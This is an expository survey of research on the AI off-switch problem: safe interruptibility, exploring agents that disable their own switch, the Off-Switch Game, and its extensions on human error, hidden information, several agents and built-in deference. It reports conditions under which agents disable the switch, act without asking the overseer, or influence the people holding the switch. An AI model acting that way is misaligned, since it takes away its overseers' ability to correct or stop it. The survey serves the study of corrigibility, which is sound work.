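An agent that never expects an interruption takes no precautions against one. Even if people have repeatedly stopped it with a heavy load in mid-air, it will plan the next lift as if it were sure to finish. Langlois and Everitt note that agents of this kind also fail to detect and avoid damage to themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar trade-off for agents whose reward function a user may change. An agent that plans as if it will control all its future actions has no incentive to block the change, but also none to protect its reward function from accidents.

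Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as stopping an agent every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. They think this case may require a completely different solution, because people would want the agent to put its work in order first. Under their definition, such preparation is a failure. Suppose the agent spends the five minutes before 2 a.m. saving its work and earns nothing during that time. The best policy without interruptions would keep working, so the agent falls short of it for a fixed share of every day, and the average gap never vanishes. An agent needs a model that includes interruptions to prepare for them, and it can use the same model to work out what it would gain by preventing them.

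### Disabling the switch by experiment

An agent with no motive to disable its off switch may still do so while exploring. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever (the "No Heaven Assumption"). If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning too restricted to destroy itself.

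The proof shows that the agent must keep trying every plan for as long as the opportunity recurs. If it stopped trying some plan, it would be ignoring the possibility that one more attempt leads to maximal reward forever, which happens in some computable environment that the agent can't tell apart from the true one. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, for which either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop taking up a steady share of the agent's time.

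Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers any event, including "the switch is disabled". Although they do not discuss off switches, the theorem implies that an agent of this kind will eventually disable its switch or lose the regular opportunity to do so. The inference doesn't directly apply to an interrupted agent, because the theorem is about the policy the agent actually follows. Theorem 18 guarantees near-optimality only for the base policy, and an agent that people constantly override may behave quite differently.

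The sum in the proof of Theorem 18 nevertheless leads to the same conclusion for Orseau and Armstrong's agent. The proof uses H actions that expose a false model, but its argument also applies to H actions that disable the switch. If the agent is in a position to take these actions in a steady share of steps, the sum is again infinite, so with probability 1 the agent will eventually disable the switch, even if an operator tries to stop it every time. This argument doesn't need the No Heaven Assumption, because the agent explores on a fixed schedule whatever its rewards. The agent would still count as safely interruptible afterwards, since the definition doesn't require the switch to keep working.

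By the earlier figures, a switch that takes five steps to disable lasts about 2,000 steps if nobody intervenes and more than 10¹⁹ if an operator always does. A watchful operator can protect the switch in practice. If θ rose fast enough to make the sum finite, the switch could survive forever, but so could false models, because the agent needs the same uninterrupted bursts to rule them out. Putting the switch out of the agent's reach avoids this conflict.

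Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to leave exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. The chance of this falls to zero over time, and in the long run Mentee earns at least as much as the mentor would. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that give a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and did better than all three, and better than its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. If the mentor never touched the off switch, Mentee's exploration would not disable it. When Mentee is in control, it maximises the reward it expects, and Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that those actions are safe.

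## Second view: an agent unsure of what people want should let them decide

The agents in the first view take their reward as given, so being stopped gives them no evidence about whether they are pursuing the right thing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. If she reaches for the switch, this is evidence that the robot has misjudged her interests, which gives it a reason to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard safe interruptibility as complementary to their work.

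### The game

The robot is considering a single action. Write U for what the action is worth to the person. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for instance by disabling the switch and going ahead. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. If the person allows the action, the result is worth U, and if she switches the robot off, it is worth 0.

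Let π(U) be the chance that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of its better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot defers if Δ is positive.

A rational person allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so a robot that defers to her gets U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. If the robot acts at once, it gets a negative U in the bad cases, and if it switches itself off, it misses the positive U in the good ones. Deferring is therefore never worse than either, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

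Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrated this in a 2019 book with a digital assistant that might book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Neth (2025) works through the example's numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The assistant believes that the hotel's worth to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks, it expects her to agree 60% of the time, and the hotel is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. The assistant still asks, but its incentive to ask falls from 8 to 0.5.

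The argument works only if the person's choice depends on U. If she allowed the action with some fixed probability p regardless of U, deferring would yield p·E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it.

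To study such cases, they assume that the person makes "soft-max" errors, which are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is:

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

She is nearly always right when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the second theorem splits Δ into a gain and a loss. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices track U. The loss is |μ| times the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess.

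Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, reduced this to a simple threshold. Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ = 10 and β = 5, the robot defers as long as the mean lies between −10 and 10. If σ falls to 5, the range narrows to between −2.5 and 2.5. As the robot learns more about what people want, its uncertainty falls and it defers less often to a person who makes errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly finds, in a different model, that if the person makes errors, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

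Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### An erring person as a player with reversed preferences

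Wängberg and colleagues objected that this analysis is not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and the person in the model is not fully rational. They also considered normally distributed beliefs and soft-max errors unrealistic in most situations.

The solution relies on the person having only two options. When she picks the worse one, she does what a rational player with the opposite preferences would do. Someone who chooses correctly 80% of the time is therefore equivalent to a rational player who has her true preferences with probability 0.8 and reversed preferences with probability 0.2. The robot can't tell which player it faces. Game theorists handle such uncertainty by adding an opening move by "Nature", called a Harsanyi transformation. Here Nature first picks U and then picks the person's preferences.

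Since a rational player's choice depends only on whether U is positive or negative, Wängberg and colleagues merge all values of U with the same sign (and count 0 as positive). This leaves four subgames, which five numbers describe:

- p⁺ is the probability that the action is good, and p⁻ = 1 − p⁺ the probability that it is bad.
- r⁺ and r⁻ are the probabilities that the person chooses correctly when the action is good and when it is bad.
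- e⁺ and e⁻ are the average values of U for good and for bad actions, so e⁻ is negative.

| Action | Person's preferences | Probability | Her reply if the robot defers | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | True | p⁺r⁺ | Allows it | e⁺ |
| Good | Reversed | p⁺(1 − r⁺) | Switches robot off | 0 |
| Bad | True | p⁻r⁻ | Switches robot off | 0 |
| Bad | Reversed | p⁻(1 − r⁻) | Allows it | e⁻ |

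The person and the robot have the same goal when she has her true preferences, but the game is zero-sum when her preferences are reversed, because any gain for the robot is then an equal loss for her by her mistaken measure.

Multiplying each result by its probability and adding up gives

value of deferring = p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻

value of acting = p⁺e⁺ + p⁻e⁻

Suppose a good action is worth 10 on average, a bad one −20, and the person is right 80% of the time in both cases. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.7, deferring is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4 and acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so the robot defers. At a probability of 0.95, deferring is worth 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4 and acting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the robot acts without asking, as it does at any probability above 8/9. Below 1/3, it switches itself off without asking, because the expected loss from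 bad actions the person wrongly allows is greater than the expected gain from good ones they allow.

Subtracting one value from the other shows that acting beats deferring when

p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ > p⁻r⁻|e⁻|

The left side is the good that the person would wrongly block, and the right side is the harm that she would rightly prevent. A person who never blocks a good action therefore gives the robot no reason to bypass her, however many bad actions she misses, but an overcautious person does. For the same robot at 0.95, if the person stops every bad action but also blocks half the good ones, deferring to her is worth only 4.75, so the robot acts without asking. If she allows every good action but also lets through half the bad ones, deferring is worth 9, and the robot asks.

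### Two faults in the reanalysis

In the June 2017 preprint, the main theorem's statement does not match its proof. The proof derives the value of deferring given above, but the statement has r⁻ where it should have 1 − r⁻. The statement therefore counts bad actions that the person correctly stops as losses for the robot. If she were always right, deferring would then be worth exactly as much as acting, which contradicts the original theorem about rational people.

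The corollary that compares the two options also contains an error. As printed, it means that the robot prefers to act if and only if

−p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0

Neither term can be positive, because e⁻ is negative, so the robot would never prefer to act, even in the example where acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4. The first term should be p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺.

The second fault also affects the corrected formula. The five numbers are sufficient only if the person's reliability doesn't depend on how good or how bad the action is, though Wängberg and colleagues present them as sufficient for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 10, and the person allows it with probability 0.6 if it is worth 1 and always if it is worth 10. Deferring is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.3. The formula multiplies her average reliability, 0.8, by the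 average worth, 5.5, and gives 4.4.

This error can change the robot's decision. If there is also a 10% chance that the action is bad, worth −5, and the person always stops it in that case, then acting is worth 0.9 × 5.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.45. Deferring is actually worth 0.9 × 5.3 = 4.77, but the formula gives 3.96, so a robot using the formula would act when it should defer.

A soft-max person is more reliable when more is at stake, so the formula always undervalues deferring to her. The mistake arises because Wängberg and colleagues merge all values of U with the same sign, arguing that rescaling the payoffs doesn't affect how anyone plays. This is true of the person's choice within one subgame, but the robot has to average over all the subgames, so it matters whether her mistakes fall on large or small values of U.

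The original formula for Δ does not have this problem. It already covered any beliefs and any π(U), and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed normal beliefs and soft-max errors only in their later analysis. The reanalysis therefore generalises less than it appears to. It adds a way to treat human error as a conflict of preferences, so that standard game theory applies, and a quick calculation that separates wrongly blocking good actions from wrongly allowing bad ones.

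### When the robot knows something the person does not

Both papers assume that the person knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

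| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. With version 1.0, agreeing would give the person an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0, the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Over the four equally likely cases, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

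The pair can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The only change from the previous plan is that old code on version 1.0, which she would have refused, now runs and earns 3. The payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can achieve. So even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her interests exactly, the best plan has it act without asking her half the time. Under this plan, she can also infer from being asked that the code is new.

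If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could safely leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less, even though both end up better off. In a second example, there are three versions of the system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0). If the person sees only the first digit, under the best plan the assistant always asks, for a payoff of 1. If she sees the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, which raises the payoff to 4/3.

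Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring. This is a serious problem for the uncertainty approach, because the systems people would most want to be able to stop are likely to know many things their supervisors don't.

### Other assumptions behind the result

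The original game has no penalty for asking, and Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that its main results depend on this. In the second hotel example, asking gains the assistant only 0.5, so if the time and annoyance of being asked lower Alice's utility by 1, the assistant should book without asking.

Carey (2018) relaxed the assumption that the robot and the person have exactly the same payoffs. Even an honest programming mistake could matter here. If it makes the robot wrongly rule out that an action is bad, then by the formula for Δ the robot expects no benefit from deferring, whatever the person knows.

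Neth questions whether a robot would value what it could learn by asking. I. J. Good's standard 1967 proof that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Designers might prefer a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a robot is sometimes better off, by its own standards, avoiding information because it could be misled. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic robot should allow for some chance that it will update incorrectly. Neth points out that any such chance, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. These arguments show that Good's result has exceptions, but not that the exceptions would be common.

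Neth's other objection is that the robot may mishear the answer. In the second hotel example, suppose the assistant has a 2% chance of mistaking a yes for a no or the reverse. Asking and obeying what it hears is then worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 39.68, less than the 40 from booking at once. Even after the assistant hears a "no", booking the hotel has an expected value of about 2.8, because Alice was very likely to want it and an apparent refusal is often a mistake. Her answer may still be worth hearing, but the assistant has no reason to commit to obeying it.

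Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation of their game. The person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### Several robots, settled goals and built-in deference

Agrawal and colleagues show that robots may not defer to a human when they act together, even if each would defer on its own. In their example, two robots each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager makes soft-max errors with β = 1. The threshold for deferring is then 0.5, so with the other robot switched off, each would ask the manager before launching. But if both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them 40/60. A robot that waits risks the manager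 running only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. The only stable outcome (in which neither robot gains by changing only its own choice) is that both launch without asking. The problem disappears if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a robot that has stopped doubting its goal, and so sees no benefit in being corrected, has the same reason as the chess robot to make an override less likely. Giving the robot the goal of human welfare doesn't remove this reason, since it could influence the few people who hold the switch without harming anyone. Clark accepts, however, that a robot with well-calibrated doubts about its goal would rather defer to a reasonably rational person.

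*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds deference into the robot's objective instead of relying on doubt. The robot maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The score with the most weight is +1 for deferring and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. Next come scores for keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. The ordinary task reward comes last, with a weight so small that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. In the one-step game, this robot always asks, whatever it knows and however often the person errs.

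It would therefore also defer to the toddler in the car. Nayebi proves that a robot can defer to people without benefiting them, and can benefit them without deferring. Guaranteeing that this design benefits people on average requires further assumptions, including that the supervisor stops the robot whenever her information suggests its action would be worse than switching it off.
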